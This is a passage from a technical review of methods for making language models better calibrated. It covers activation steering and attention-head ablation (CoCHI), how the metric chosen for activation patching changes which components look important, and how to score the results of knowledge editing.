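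Llama's results on PopQA show why ECE is a poor measure for choosing the best strength. Replacing the ten components' activations with fixed averages gave the lowest ECE of all, 0.018, and a Brier score of 0.161. Steering at α = 0.5 gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.146). Replacing the activations seems to have brought average confidence close to accuracy while removing most of the differences in confidence between answers, much as the clamping edit did in the running example.

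A control experiment suggests why steering mostly changes the overall level of confidence. On Qwen and PopQA, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the model's wrong answers with other wrong answers. The logit difference fell by an average of 7.71 when the replacement was a plausible wrong answer, 8.68 when it was an unrelated one, and 8.50 when it was the correct answer. They conclude that the components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. A vector built from such components can lower confidence, but there is little reason to expect it to do so more for wrong answers than for right ones.

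Recalibrating the stated numbers worked better in all four cases that they compared.

| Model and dataset | Original ECE | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.103 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.074 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.088 |

Temperature scaling fails on PopQA and NQOpen because it can lower a confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it. If only about 20% of the answers are right, a gap of at least 0.3 remains between confidence and accuracy. Platt scaling can also shift the confidence, which removes the gap. The comparison favours steering somewhat, since its best strength was chosen on the same data used to report its results, while the recalibration methods were fitted and tested on separate data.

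Zhao and colleagues present their edit as evidence about how the model produces its confidence, and don't claim that it beats recalibration. The results are fairly strong evidence that the edited components influence stated confidence. Steering also reduced the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA. Unlike recalibration, steering acts on the network, so in principle it could bring information about correctness into the stated number. Comparing Brier scores after recalibrating both the original and the steered model would show whether it does.

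### Suppressing attention heads

*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) also edited a few components to reduce overconfidence, but measured the probabilities of the answer options. Its method, CoCHI, switches off some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. CoCHI sorts up to 40 example questions by whether the model was right and whether its confidence was at least 0.5. For each group, it learns which heads the model needs to reproduce its answers. It then selects heads that support confident errors and heads that don't support confident correct answers, and sets the output of the 8 or 10 strongest to zero.

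The CoCHI experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on five sets of four-option questions. The main results compare CoCHI with other calibration methods, not with the unedited model. But temperature scaling never changes the top answer, so its accuracy is the same as the unedited model's. These are the results for Llama on two of the datasets.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
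|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Temperature scaling | 60.1% | 0.057 | 0.521 | 0.194 |
| MMLU | CoCHI | 61.2% | 0.049 | 0.517 | 0.174 |
| OpenBookQA | Temperature scaling | 68.3% | 0.062 | 0.578 | 0.185 |
| OpenBookQA | CoCHI | 67.0% | 0.052 | 0.507 | 0.173 |

On MMLU, the difference in log loss is much smaller than the variation Ren and colleagues report for either method (±0.014 and ±0.024). On OpenBookQA, the difference is several times the variation, even though accuracy fell slightly. Temperature scaling can't reduce refinement loss, so CoCHI may have made the probabilities on OpenBookQA more informative. It may also have corrected a distortion that temperature scaling can't. A comparison with Platt scaling or a more flexible method would help distinguish these possibilities.

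CoCHI's Brier score of 0.174 on MMLU is too low to be a four-class score. A wrong prediction has a four-class Brier score of at least 0.5, so with 38.8% of answers wrong, the average would be at least 0.194. The study must therefore use another version, probably one that compares the confidence in the top answer with whether that answer is right.

That version is weak when an edit can change the model's answers, because the edit then changes the outcome as well as the forecast. Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 60%. An edit lowers both its accuracy and its confidence to 30%. If the other three options share the remaining probability equally, the scores are as follows.

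| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for "my answer is right" | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Log loss for "my answer is right" | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Four-class Brier score | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Four-class log loss | 1.11 | 1.38 |

The edited model gets half as many questions right, yet the first two scores improve because it is easier to predict that a poor model will be wrong. The four-class scores get worse because they always compare the model with the correct option. CoCHI mostly kept accuracy within a few points of the original, which limits this problem. Still, the four-class score is the better choice whenever an edit can change answers.

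The choice of heads also needs a better control. Ren and colleagues report that a random mask of matched size cut accuracy on MMLU to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and removing ten at random would not usually lower accuracy that far. The random mask probably matched the size of a larger, earlier selection of heads, whose removal cut accuracy to 22%. A fairer test would use many random masks of exactly ten heads, chosen by the same search for low ECE.

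### Why patching metrics disagree

Researchers patch activations from a clean run (with the original prompt) into a corrupted one and measure how far the output moves back toward the clean run's output. This is an effect size, and the scale used to measure it affects which components appear important.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares scales on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of MLP layers (blocks that process each position separately), five adjacent layers at a time. Because an influential earlier study had concluded that the model recalls facts mainly at the subject's last token, they divided the total effect at that token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

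| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the metric is probability, the last token has by far the largest effect under both corruptions. When the metric is the difference between the logits of the two answers, the last token's effect is only slightly the largest under the first corruption and is no longer the largest under the second.

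The softmax function can explain such a disagreement. In a two-answer model, let z be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose z is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. Restoring component A adds 1 to z, restoring B adds 3, and restoring C, which works against the correct answer, subtracts 2.

| Metric | A | B | C | B's effect divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
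| Logit difference | +1.00 | +3.00 | −2.00 | 3.0 |
| Log probability of the correct answer | +0.97 | +2.70 | −1.98 | 2.8 |
| Reduction in KL divergence from the clean run | +0.95 | +2.65 | −1.95 | 2.8 |
| Probability of the correct answer | +0.029 | +0.251 | −0.016 | 8.5 |

When the starting probability is low, each extra unit of logit adds more probability than the one before. Measuring effects in probability therefore exaggerates the largest ones and hides the small ones. If a fact's recovery depends on one strong contribution and several weaker ones, the strong one can seem to account for nearly all of the recovery.

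Probability also can't fall below zero, which hides components like C. For example, given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small should predict "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads that push the model away from the correct name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. For probability, the threshold was −0.027. But the correct name's probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so the effect could never be below −0.03. One of the two heads reached only −0.022 and was missed. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and measuring probability detected neither head. Measuring the logit difference still detected negative heads.

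Log probability has no lower bound, and at low probabilities it behaves almost like the logit difference. At high probabilities it flattens. If the researcher instead patches corrupted activations into the clean run, z starts at 4 and the correct answer's probability at 0.982. Lowering z by 1 reduces the log probability by 0.03, and lowering it by 3 reduces it by 0.30, almost ten times as much. Log probability is therefore better suited to patching clean activations into the corrupted run than the reverse, while the logit difference is equally sensitive in both directions.

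With a full vocabulary, log probability also depends on every other token, since

ln p_r = z_r − ln Σ_j e^(z_j),

where r is the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. It raises the probability of "Mary" but contributes nothing to the choice between "Mary" and "John", and the logit difference correctly ignores it. This is an advantage when the question is how the model chooses between the two names, and a drawback when the question is how it knows that a name should come next.

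The logit difference doesn't change when both answers lose the same proportion of their probability to a third token. KL divergence does change, because it covers the whole distribution, but it doesn't show which answer gained. A reasonable choice is to rank components by logit difference, then check the total probability of the two answers. If the aim is to reproduce the whole clean output distribution, KL divergence is the better main metric.

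Of these metrics, only log probability is directly a proper score (log loss with the sign reversed). But researchers usually patch a model to explain its behaviour, whether or not its answers are correct. GPT-2 XL completed only 49% of the factual prompts correctly, so patching towards the true answer often measures support for an answer that the model wouldn't have given even in the clean run.

### Edited facts

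Knowledge editing complicates scoring because the edit changes what counts as the right answer. If a company appoints a new chief executive and researchers update the model, the new name is the correct outcome, and log loss on questions about the post is a proper score. Many experiments instead insert a deliberate falsehood, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, to test whether the editing method works. The probability the model then assigns to "Rome" measures the size of the edit's effect, not the model's accuracy.

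A common test of success is whether the new answer has become more likely than the old one. A method can pass this test every time and still leave the model underconfident. Suppose it makes 1,000 true updates and raises each new answer's probability to 0.6. The success rate is 100% and every top answer is right, but the average confidence is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.4 and the log loss is 0.51. Underconfidence is a natural result if the method stops, or the researchers stop tuning it, as soon as the new answer is more likely than the old one.

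Raising the probability of every new answer to nearly 1 can worsen the expected score if some updates are wrong. Suppose 5% of the updates come from mistaken reports, and the old answer is still correct in those cases. If the model divides its probability between the old and new answers, giving the new one 0.95 has an expected log loss of 0.20, while giving it 0.999 has an expected log loss of 0.35. The edited model's confidence in the new answers should roughly match the reliability of their source, which researchers can estimate by checking a sample of the updates.

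Some questions also have several correct answers. If a company has two chief executives, and reference texts name each of them half of the time, an edit that gives one a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.01 passes the usual test. Its expected log loss against the reference texts is 2.31, compared with 0.71 for an edit that gives each of them 0.49. For such facts, researchers should edit towards a distribution over answers and score the result against that distribution, which they can't do with a success rate that recognises only one new answer.

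Facts that the edit should leave alone need their own scores. For example, editing the Eiffel Tower's location shouldn't change the model's answer about the Louvre's. Where the correct answers are known, log loss shows whether the edit made the model's predictions worse, and total variation or KL divergence shows how much they changed. Anand's 1,000 edits left exam accuracy unchanged but made confidence on unedited facts much less reliable. An average over edited and unedited facts could hide such damage, because the edited facts improve by several nats each and can outweigh small losses on a much larger number of unedited ones.
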